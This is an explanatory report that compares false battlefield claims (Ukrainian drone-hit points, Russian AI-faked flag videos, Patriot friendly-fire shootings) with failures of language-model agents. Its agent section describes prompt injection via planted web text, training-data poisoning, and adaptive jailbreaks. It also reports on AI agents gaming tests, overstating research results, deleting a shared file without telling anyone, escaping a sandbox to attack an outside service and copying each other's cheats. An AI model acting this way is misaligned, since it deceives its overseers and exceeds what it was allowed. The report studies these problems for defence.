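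Andrii Hrytseniuk, the head of Brave1, said "the battlefield itself" had dictated the greater emphasis on infantry. Russian forces had pulled their equipment back from the front and were attacking in small groups on foot. Ukrainian officials counted more than 18,000 Russian soldiers "eliminated" by drones in September 2025, and more than 35,200 killed or incapacitated in April 2026. The points probably contributed to the increase, but so did Russia's high-casualty infantry attacks, and the two counts may not use the same definition.

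Emil Kastehelmi, an analyst at the Finnish Black Bird Group, pointed out that Ukrainian casualty reports do not separate the dead from the wounded, some of whom may return to fight. A count of casualties can therefore exceed permanent losses, as the truck claims did in Laos. Even so, Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, thought the losses were preventing Russia from building up reserves. But he said that "just killing Russian infantry" would not win the war, and that the most important thing was for Ukraine to expand its strikes deeper behind the front.

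His point applies to any list of values. If the ministry values infantry too highly, units will attack soldiers when hitting a supply truck would help more in the battle, and their scores will still rise. This is the danger Goodhart's law describes. The ministry has repeatedly corrected the values, but one national list cannot reflect what matters most in each sector on a given day. Units with few targets also earn fewer drones, however badly they need them, although normal supplies limit that harm.

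### Double claims and strikes on decoys

Ukraine recorded about 105,800 drone hits in January 2026 and 257,264 in October, according to *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026). A hit means the drone struck its target, whether or not the target was destroyed. The totals do not show how many claims Brave1 rejected, how many were duplicates, or how many of the targets hit were decoys, so the risk that duplicates or decoys were counted has to be judged from how the checks work.

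Two units that attack the same vehicle can each submit genuine footage. Since the claims go into one system, Brave1 can compare times and places, which should expose most attempts to claim a single strike twice. Credit is harder to assign when one unit stops a vehicle and another burns it an hour later, because both units hit a real target but Russia lost only one vehicle.

Decoys are harder to detect. As with the cockpit video from Kosovo, a second view from above may confirm the hit without showing that the target was a decoy. A surveillance drone can get better evidence by moving in close, but the unit gains nothing from checking a strike that already seems to count.

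The number of claims also limits how carefully anyone can check them. October's total averages about 8,300 hits a day. If each took five minutes to review, Brave1 would need nearly 90 people working eight hours a day, plus time to review any claims they rejected.

Mistakes can also affect software trained on battlefield images. Averre reports that Avengers Labs, a platform built by DELTA's developers, holds about five million labelled battlefield images, most of them from DELTA, for training target-recognition systems.

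### Flags in towns Russia had not captured

Russian units staged captures before they had AI video. UNITED24 Media's *Five-Meter-Tall Russians Go to War* describes small groups that slipped between Ukrainian positions, unfurled a flag in front of a drone and fled or, more often, died soon afterwards. The outlet has Ukrainian state backing, but the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group, also describes the tactic and dates it to at least September 2025. The soldiers and flags were real, but their presence did not mean that Russia controlled the town.

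For *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026), analysts at the Institute for the Study of War checked flag videos for visual errors, ran them through commercial AI-detection software, and compared the places shown with their own map of the front. They found at least 35 suspected videos between 1 June and 30 August 2026, with eight in June, 13 in July and 14 in August. The software detected AI alteration with high confidence in at least 10 of them.

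The other 25 may also be fake. ISW found that the software sometimes missed alterations that a trained observer could easily see, such as a flag melting into a roof in one video and an implausibly large soldier vanishing in another. The analysts chose the 35 videos because they looked suspicious, so 10 in 35 is not an estimate of the share of all Russian capture videos that are fake.

Analysts normally check battlefield video by matching buildings and roads to satellite images. This method does not expose these fakes, because the background is often real drone footage of the town, with a soldier and flag added. Quick cuts and camera movement also leave viewers less time to notice mistakes. ISW therefore advises looking closely at the soldier and the flag.

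The videos featured at least 10 regiments and brigades. ISW considers them a grassroots effort by some units and military bloggers, not standard practice across the army. One blogger credited the 36th Motorized Rifle Brigade with capturing seven settlements more than 10 kilometres beyond the Russian front line. A Ukrainian observer had reported in March that the brigade's superiors had investigated it and found it had exaggerated its gains.

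### Reports that reach the Kremlin

A Financial Times article, summarised in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026), described how such claims pass up the chain of command. An unnamed source said that an officer who claims to have captured a settlement boasts to his colonel, who boasts to a general, and so on up to the General Staff and President Vladimir Putin. By the time they have all reported it, the source said, "our troops are already retreating". Each officer gains by passing on good news and risks blame for questioning it.

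The gap between claimed and mapped territory was large in 2025, before the AI videos, and widened in 2026. UNITED24 Media gives ISW's comparison with the Russian Defence Ministry's claims for 2025. Pressorg24's *российские генералы начали показывать Путину фейковые победы в Украине* gives the longer comparison for 2026 and also summarises the Financial Times article. The September figures are from *Five-Meter-Tall Russians Go to War*.

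| Period | Russian claim (sq km) | Independent estimates of ground captured (sq km) |
|---|---|---|
| January to late September 2025 | over 4,600 | 3,434 |
| January to September 2026 | 6,500 | at most 1,500 |
| September 2026 alone | 1,301 | 177.1 and 175.5 |

One of the two estimates for September 2026 comes from a pro-Russian mapping project, which had no obvious reason to understate Russia's gains. ISW's figure of 175.5 square kilometres counts only Russia's gains. After subtracting the ground Russia lost, ISW estimated that Russia ended the month with about 81 square kilometres less than it started with.

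Independent maps also contain errors. For April 2026, the Ukrainian group DeepState recorded a Russian gain of 141 square kilometres, while ISW recorded a loss of 116, according to Kyiv Post. But that difference of 257 square kilometres is too small to explain a September claim that exceeds both estimates by more than 1,100.

Russia's real advance slowed sharply in 2026 while its claims kept growing, so the gap between them widened. AI video may not have caused this, since officials could have exaggerated without any video, but the slowdown gave units more reason to fabricate evidence.

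It is also unclear how far Putin himself believes the claims. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Former top officials say Putin being misled about progress of war* (2026) reports that two former senior Kremlin officials told the Financial Times he was increasingly deluded about the army's progress. ISW thinks the Kremlin deliberately exaggerates gains to persuade Western governments that Russia's victory is inevitable. Both accounts could be true, and Putin's public statements would be much the same whether or not he believed the claims.

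### Orders based on false captures

The source quoted by the Financial Times said that commanders base their next orders on the false report. They order troops to hold a town, or to advance from it, when no Russian soldiers are there. According to Pressorg24, the source blamed this for huge losses on both sides. A Russian military blogger also warned that distorted reports mislead commanders and get soldiers killed, according to *Venäjän joukoissa leviää tekoälyhuijaus, sotilaita lähetetään verilöylyyn* (Rydman, 2026).

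Neither account includes a count of the dead, but false reports of success can clearly get soldiers killed. If a regiment falsely reports capturing town A, headquarters might order another unit to pass through A and attack town B. That unit would drive into A expecting friendly troops and meet Ukrainian fire, and Russian artillery might hold back for fear of hitting its own side. The officer who made the claim could warn the unit only by admitting the lie, and might instead send more men into A to try to make the report true.

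Commanders have reportedly punished some of the officers responsible. In July 2026 a video showed an oversized soldier with a flag at Bilyi Kolodyaz, a village in Kharkiv Oblast, and a blogger credited the 127th Motorized Rifle Regiment with capturing it. Three days later, a source that follows Russia's northern forces reported that their commander had dismissed the heads of the regiment and one of its battalions. Yet Russia's Defence Ministry announced the capture of the village about a week after the video appeared, while Ukraine's General Staff placed Russian troops 10 kilometres away.

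On 5 December 2026 the military analyst Rob Lee said that Russia had recently removed another regiment's commander for using AI-altered videos as evidence of advances. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains* (2026) places the regiment near Dobropillia, a town in Donetsk Oblast. ISW treated the report as unconfirmed and could not tell whether the removal was part of a serious effort to stop false reporting or an isolated case. Superiors have also rewarded false claims. Euromaidan Press' *Putin clings to phantom victories as generals feed him battlefield fiction* (2025) reports that in late 2025 a Russian commander received Russia's highest military honour for his claimed capture of Kupiansk, and that President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared at the entrance to the town days later.

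### Cheaper fakes

Staging a flag-raising used to require soldiers who could reach the town and were likely to die there, but a commercial video generator can now fake one in a few minutes from footage of the place. ISW's detection software traced some of the videos to OpenAI's Sora and to Seedance, from the Chinese company ByteDance.

A simple calculation shows how lower costs change the incentive. Suppose an officer gains G if a false claim succeeds and loses L if it fails. Producing the evidence costs c, and checkers catch a share q of the fakes. Faking pays when

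(1 − q)G − qL > c, or q < (G − c)/(G + L)

Suppose the gain from an undetected fake, G, and the penalty for a detected one, L, are both 10. If a staged video costs 8, faking is worthwhile only while checkers catch fewer than 10 percent of fakes. If an AI-generated video costs almost nothing, faking is worthwhile until they catch about half. A detection rate high enough to deter staged videos could therefore be far too low to deter AI-generated ones.

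Fakes have also spread beyond flags. *Russian forces keep faking sweeping advances with AI* (Katola, 2026) reports that a blogger posted a clip of a supposed Russian artillery strike in Druzhkivka in November 2026, and that ISW cited it as AI-doctored. Ukraine's points scheme relies on videos of strikes. Requiring two videos offers little protection if one person can generate both, but DELTA also receives live feeds from drones. Footage that reaches the checkers directly from the drone is much harder to fake than a file the unit uploads later.

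### Auditing a random sample

Nobody could investigate 257,264 hits a month in depth, but an auditor could choose 100 at random and compare each claim with evidence the unit did not supply, such as satellite images, intercepted radio calls or, where possible, an inspection of the wreck.

If 12 of the 100 fail the check, the estimated false share is 12 percent. Another random sample would probably give a slightly different result, so the estimate needs a margin of error. One standard method, the Wilson interval, gives the limits as

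[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share that failed, n is the number of claims checked and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. With p = 0.12 and n = 100, the interval runs from about 7 to 20 percent. Applied to October's total, that would mean between 18,000 and 51,000 false hits, with a best estimate of about 31,000. Checking 1,000 claims and finding 120 false would narrow the interval to about 10 to 14 percent. The precision depends almost entirely on the size of the sample, not on the total number of claims.

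Someone outside the reporting chain must choose the sample. Suppose a unit has made 1,000 claims, of which 120 are false. If its commander knows which ones are false and picks the 100 for inspection, all 100 can be genuine. The auditor would find no failures, and the same formula would wrongly put the false share below 4 percent. A larger sample chosen the same way would only make the auditor more confident in the wrong answer. The auditor should also draw the sample after units have submitted their claims, so nobody can prepare better evidence for the ones that will be checked.

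Brave1 is outside Ukraine's combat units, but it designed the scheme and verifies the hits, so it has an interest in a good result. An auditor who reported to neither Brave1 nor the Defence Ministry would be more credible.

Some claims will be impossible to settle, as in Kosovo. The auditor should not drop these or count them as true. If 12 of 100 sampled claims prove false and another 18 remain uncertain, the false share of the sample is between 12 and 30 percent, before allowing for sampling error.

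A small audit can measure how common false claims are but does little to deter them. If it checks 100 of 257,264 claims, each claim has a 0.04 percent chance of selection. If the audit were the only check and faking took no money or effort, the penalty would have to be about 2,600 times the gain to make faking unprofitable. Deterrence would still depend mostly on the routine checks.

Claims to have captured settlements are few enough to check individually. Russia's Defence Ministry claimed more than 220 settlements between January and 19 September 2026, fewer than one a day. A headquarters could send its own reconnaissance drone over each one before issuing the next order, as long as the drone's crew did not report to the officer who had claimed the settlement.

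## Language-model agents: planted information and self-reported success, 2023 to 2026

A false report that a town has fallen can send soldiers into an ambush even if every drone and radio works properly, and software that acts on text runs a similar risk. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it open web pages, send messages, run code or place orders. It is therefore a sense-and-decide system whose input is text. The model reads a request and whatever material it finds, then chooses an action, and the result becomes the next text it reads. At the end, the same model usually reports how well the work went.

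An outsider can plant text that changes what a language-model agent does. Even without an outsider, the owner can misjudge the agent by relying on a score that it can raise without doing the work.

### Instructions and false facts in the agent's reading

Suppose a company asks an agent to compare three suppliers and order from the cheapest. The request and the suppliers' web pages reach the model as one sequence of text. Developers mark which parts come from the company and train the model to prioritize them, but the model learned this distinction only from examples and can make mistakes. If a supplier hides an instruction in its page, the model may follow it as though the company had written it.

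Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) defines it as instructions embedded in content that an agent retrieves, such as a document, a support ticket or the output of a tool. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) described it when companies were just beginning to connect chatbots to web search. It soon affected commercial products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads office documents and email. A flaw in Copilot known as EchoLeak let an attacker extract data without the user doing anything, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026).

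A supplier could also post a false price, which would work like a decoy. The agent would still be trying to find the cheapest offer, but it would order from the wrong company. Training the model to ignore instructions in web pages would not help, because the page contains none. The agent would need to check the price against a second source that had not copied the supplier's page.

### Poisoned training text

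An attacker can also act earlier, by planting text in a model's training data. Developers collect much of that data from the public web, where anyone can publish.

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute measured how much text an attacker would need to poison a language model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data that included documents pairing a rare trigger phrase with gibberish. They then checked whether each model produced gibberish when given the phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, while 100 did not work reliably.

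The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If the attacker had needed a constant share of the training text, 250 documents for the smallest model would have meant more than 5,000 for the largest. A larger collection of clean text therefore protected models much less than one might expect.

Gibberish is fairly harmless and easy to measure. The study did not show that 250 documents could teach a model something subtler, such as approving one supplier's invoices, and the leading models of 2026 have far more than 13 billion parameters. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that contaminating a much larger share of the data, 1 to 5 percent, was enough to make models dishonest in unrelated areas. Even 1 percent of a large training collection would be millions of documents, so that attack is more realistic against the small,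 specialised data sets that companies use to adapt a finished model.

As with poisoned images, ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the weakness.

### Defences against an attacker who adapts

Developers have tried to stop planted instructions by marking outside text more clearly, training models to ignore commands in it, and using a second model to filter out suspicious passages. Many of these defences did well in their designers' tests, which usually used a fixed list of known attacks.

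Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt. Some were meant to stop planted instructions, and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get round a model's safeguards. The designers of most of the 12 had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Nasr and colleagues used programs that generated attacks, kept those that came closest to working and modified them, and also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences.

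The result shows that the original tests had measured resistance to old attacks, a problem DARPA also faced with its testbed for image classifiers. It is weak evidence of how often an ordinary web page would defeat these defences, since few attackers would make so much effort.

Models have improved since then. According to Cross, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13 percent of instructions planted in outside material and 99.99 percent of direct attempts to override its rules. The model therefore failed about 290 times as often against planted instructions as against direct attempts (2.87 percent against 0.01 percent). With a 2.87 percent failure rate, an agent that encountered 100 planted instructions would follow at least one about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.9713¹⁰⁰), assuming each had an independent chance of working.

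Public contests better show what persistent attackers can do. The AI security company Gray Swan ran one with the UK institute in March and April 2025. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to carry out 44 harmful actions, and 62,000 of the attempts, or 3.4 percent, succeeded (Gray Swan, 2025). In a contest the company held in November 2026, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3 percent against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The contests had different tasks and covered jailbreaks as well as planted instructions, so the figures do not measure a trend. At the November rates, an attacker whose attempts were independent would have an even chance of success after about 230 attempts against GPT-6.1 Terra and six against Nemotron.

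PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* gives agents long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and plants attacks in the material. The company reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon, which it says no other known benchmark had broken. PromptArmor works in AI security, so it has an interest in showing that the danger persists, but a single working attack refutes a claim of complete protection.

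Filters can also have low precision when attacks are rare. Suppose one web page in 10,000 contains a planted instruction, and a filter catches 99 percent of those pages while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. Out of a million pages, it will flag 99 that contain an attack and 9,999 that do not, so its precision is about 1 percent. An owner who blocks every flagged page will lose a lot of useful material, and one who asks a person to review them will give that person about a hundred false alarms for every real attack.

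Limiting what the agent can do after it has read outside text is often safer. If the agent that compares suppliers cannot place orders or read the company's email, a planted instruction can spoil the comparison but cannot make the agent spend money or leak messages. These limits work even against attacks nobody has thought of, but they also make the agent much less useful.

### How rewarding a score can teach cheating

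Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task repeatedly, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. NIST, the American standards agency, notes that developers must design these tasks carefully to keep models from learning unintended solutions that earn a high reward. Researchers call the use of such solutions reward hacking, or cheating. For example, an agent told to make a program pass its tests might edit the tests.

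A simplified version of the training shows how quickly the habit can grow. Suppose developers keep every attempt that passes and train the model to imitate those attempts. A cheat passes with probability c and an honest attempt with probability h. Each round multiplies the odds of cheating (the ratio of cheats to honest attempts) by c/h, so after n rounds

odds of cheating = starting odds × (c/h)ⁿ

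If cheating attempts pass 90 percent of the time and honest attempts 30 percent, the odds of cheating triple each round. A model that begins by cheating in 5 percent of attempts will cheat in 14 percent after one round, 32 percent after two and 59 percent after three. This can happen without anyone intending it, and the score rises throughout.

Suppose that reviewers discard a share q of the cheats. Cheating becomes rarer only if c(1 − q) is less than h, so q must exceed 1 − h/c. With the figures above, reviewers must catch more than two thirds of the cheats. If the task is so hard that honest attempts pass only 3 percent of the time, reviewers must catch about 97 percent of the cheats. Real training is more complicated, but the calculation suggests that hard tasks with weak checks are the most likely to teach a model to cheat.

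Instructions can have a similar effect without further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33 percent cheated in the first round. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) point out that when a single test score decides whether an agent has built a good machine-learning model, the agent can tamper with the scoring program or look at the test data during training.

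### Measured rates of cheating

In December 2026, Gray Swan published the widest recent comparison, of 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company ran each model through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated working environments and repeated every variant five times. The company counted cases of tampering with the scorer, crossing a forbidden boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeated its purpose. In one run, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

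| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide because there were only 25 scenarios. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so the order of the leading models is uncertain. But the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent is too large for error to plausibly explain. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers.

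The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where a model must find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as doing something that the rules prohibit or that lies outside the task, whether or not the model meant to deceive. Every model tried it at least some of the time. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives rates of 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because it used another language model to detect cheating, and that model may have missed cases.

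One test was impossible to complete because AISI had set it up wrongly. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

Cheating rates from different tests are hard to compare because some tests offer far more temptation than others. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from a research group that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, cites a test of Claude Opus 4.6 on an early version of MirrorCode, a set of programming tasks. The model attempted to cheat in about 80 percent of runs, often by trying to steal the grading criteria.

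### Overstated research reports

An agent can also do weak work and describe it as a success. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found this when it asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way to train a language model, giving each 3,000 hours of GPU time. The researchers compared the results with a method from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

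On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. It also made training much slower. After Epoch adjusted for the slowdown and excluded gains from outside the task's scope, the figure fell to 15 percent. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all, although Fable 5 reported in its write-up that it had.

Much of the apparent improvement came from repetition. Both models reran nearly identical experiments, so that chance would sometimes produce a better score. If a method does nothing and its scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. The same selection effect made the record nights in Laos look better than they were, except that here the agents created the record themselves. Running the chosen method again, or also giving the old method ten tries, would reveal this effect.

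The transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing them "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). Fable 5's final report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Both reports described their methods as more original than they were. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking but could not tell how much was deliberate and how much confusion.

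GPT-6 Astra, a newer model whose training data probably included the human paper, scored higher by partly rebuilding the published method. It searched the code for the method's name but did not mention the method in its report. All these results come from one research task, so they cannot show how often agents overstate their work in general. On this task, someone who read only the reports would have got the wrong impression, and Epoch's researchers had to check every result.

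Asking an agent afterwards whether it cheated is not a reliable check. In AISI's tests, models did not consistently admit to cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Checkers also cannot rely on the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Models often did not mention the cheat there, and some considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

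When agents work in teams, one agent's output becomes another's input. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six leading models, Vaid studied how this affects cheating. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing that a teammate had, and 94 percent cheated if the record showed that the teammate's cheating had been accepted.

Rejecting the cheat did little to stop agents from copying it. When Vaid changed only the label from "accepted" to "rejected", most agents still copied the cheat, and 34 percent cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected it. The cheating also carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new task with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen only an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with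 2 percent of the rest.

A similar case occurred outside a planned experiment in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, while looking for the answers. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated used an unapproved bulletin board to exchange more than 70,000 messages about how to deceive the test's automatic scorer. The incident does not show whether the messages caused the cheating or only helped agents that would have cheated anyway. Vaid's experiments are better evidence on this because they varied what the agents saw.

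When an agent's cheat is left in the shared record, it redirects the teammates that read it much as a planted instruction would, even though nobody planted it as an attack. Marking the cheat as rejected is not enough, so the owner should remove it from the record.

### Enemy action and self-made error

The comparison with wartime reporting fits both causes of a false score well. A planted web page can mislead an agent that is trying to follow its owner's request, as the burning wrecks in Laos could mislead an honest crew. Scores can also be inflated without an enemy, as happened with the gunship crews' rule for counting hits and with Epoch's agents, which had no internet access and so could not have encountered a planted page.

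The remedies therefore differ. Against an outsider, the owner can check where text comes from, restrict the agent's powers and hire people to test the system by attacking it. Those measures would not have stopped Epoch's agents from rerunning their experiments. Stricter scoring would have helped there, but it would not stop a hidden instruction on a supplier's page from working. Faisal reports that Gray Swan's ranking also changes with the kind of failure. The seven models that cheated least came from OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest against planted instructions. An owner who chose a model by its cheating rate alone could therefore choose one that outsiders can redirect more easily.

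The obvious way to prevent cheating is to remove the shortcut, for example by storing the answers where the agent cannot reach them. NIST uses the term "solution contamination" for cases in which an agent solves a test with information it was not supposed to have. Another common idea is to hide some of the tests so that the agent cannot tailor its work to them. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that hidden tests added very little to the detection of cheating on programming problems, whereas a language model reviewing the work was highly effective in clear cases; relying on that reviewer in unclear cases would be a mistake.

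Owners of agents can also run the same agent hundreds of times on a task whose true answer they know, an advantage that no air force had in Laos. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds detectable shortcuts to the tasks, so that a program can tell automatically when an agent has taken one. These shortcuts are decoys that the owner sets for its own system, and they provide undisputed ground truth about what the agent did.

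The comparison is weaker on motive. A Russian officer who fakes a flag-raising wants a medal or fears his colonel, and a credible threat of punishment may deter him. An agent has no career to protect, and its tendency to cheat comes largely from training. Its developers can try to change that tendency, and any change, whether successful or mistaken, will reach every copy of the model at once.

### Whether low rates mean the problem is solvable

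The best models' low cheating rates are strong evidence that rewarding a score does not make cheating unavoidable. On Gray Swan's test, Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1 percent for Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0 to 19.5 percent of runs, compared with 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, though Flash may not be their direct predecessor. AISI found no clear relationship between capability and cheating, and concluded that the details of training matter a great deal. If so, developers whose models cheat often could reduce cheating without making the models less capable.

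A low rate on a test is still weaker evidence than a low rate in real use. MIRI reports that in March 2026 Anthropic caught Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes identifying the benchmark it was taking, then finding and decoding the answers online. A model that can identify a test might also behave better during the test than in real use. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data. This reduces the risk but does not remove it, because a model might recognise the general style of such tests.

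Rare cheating is also harder to measure. If an agent cheats in 0.8 percent of its runs, an auditor who thoroughly checks 100 random runs has about a 45 percent chance of finding no cheating (0.992¹⁰⁰). Yet an owner who runs the agent 10,000 times a day should expect about 80 cases of cheating a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each case can do. If the agent doctors the tests for 80 programs, a company may have to make some repairs, but a single agent that breaks into another firm's computers to find an answer can do far more harm.

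## Operators who rely on the machine's output, 2003 to 2026

Armed forces often guard against faulty software by requiring a person to approve each attack. This works only if that person notices a wrong answer and is willing to reject it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or despite contrary evidence, makes both less likely. It can lead someone to act on wrong advice, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, of rejecting advice that is more reliable than their own judgement.

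A decoy or false signal that gets past the sensors and the classifier still has to get past the operator, if there is one, so how carefully operators check the machine's output affects how much a deception can achieve.

### How much time a reviewer has

Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One reviewer working all 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each target, and ten would have about 14 minutes. If the ten each worked an eight-hour shift, they would have just under five minutes per target, or half that if two people had to judge every target independently. With one reviewer per target, spending an hour on each would take 125 people working eight-hour shifts.

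In 86 seconds, a reviewer can read a summary and confirm that the coordinates match the named building, but doesn't have time to order a new photograph or search another agency's files. Under time pressure, reviewers can catch a typing error, but they are likely to accept the basic claim about the building without checking it.

Reviewers also check less carefully when they see many proposals and most are correct. If 98 percent are right, a reviewer who approves everything will be right 98 percent of the time, and after a few hundred good proposals even a careful reviewer has learned that checking rarely changes the result. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

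A display can hide the reasons to doubt what it shows. A radar operator may see the symbol for a missile but not how close the software came to classifying the object as an aircraft. A marked building looks the same on a map whether its record is a week old or ten years old. The analysts at Nakhon Phanom could at least check by switching on a microphone and listening for engines.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

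On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the American-led invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. Both crew members died. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered many types available worldwide, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's flight path met these criteria as it began its descent.

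The battery's crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide. The Tornado's IFF equipment had failed without its crew knowing, most likely because it lost power. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace picture.

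The crew's IFF query was not an independent check, because the computer already used the lack of a reply as one of its signs of a hostile missile. The missing reply must still have seemed to confirm the danger.

After the shooting, commanders told the batteries to keep their launchers on standby to allow a second look before firing. The system itself stayed in automatic mode. Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems, describes in *Patriot Wars* how this arrangement failed.

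Electromagnetic interference produced a radar track of a nonexistent ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters, intending only to prepare, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. Because the system was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the ballistic missile but found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the pilot was killed. The officer had either not known or not remembered what his order would do, so the second look provided for in the procedure never took place.

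According to Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two hit friendly aircraft, so their precision was 82 percent. The nine missiles appeared among some 41,000 coalition flights (Defense Science Board, 2005), which means the units made about one mistake per 20,000 flights. At one mistake per 1,000 flights, they would have shot down 41 friendly aircraft, and their precision would have been only 18 percent.

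### What the inquiries blamed

The contributory factors listed by the British inquiry included the classification criteria, the rules for opening fire, training, the battery's isolation, both sides' IFF problems and the planning of air routes. It found that the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice in recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules.

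An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the F/A-18 case because he had not stopped the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought this judgement relied on hindsight. The Defense Science Board criticised the largely automatic way of operating, which suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace full of friendly aircraft, and recommended giving operators more control.

In his 2007 report, Hawley attributes the shootings partly to automation bias but traces that bias to designers, trainers and commanders. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not cover this. In *Machine Failing* (2024), Ding also uses the shootings to argue that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software contribute to accidents.

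If crews fire because the Army has taught them to trust the symbol on the screen, telling individual operators to be more sceptical would do little while the rules and drills still reward a quick launch. Kahn and colleagues point out that when an organisation orders its staff to trust software more than it deserves, it can cause the same errors as automation bias, but the remedy has to come from higher up the chain of command.

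Better-connected forces still make such mistakes. In December 2024 a US Navy ship shot down an American Super Hornet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a missile fired by Yemen's Houthis, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait*. The misidentification alone does not show how much the ship's crew relied on software.

### Experiments on aircraft identification

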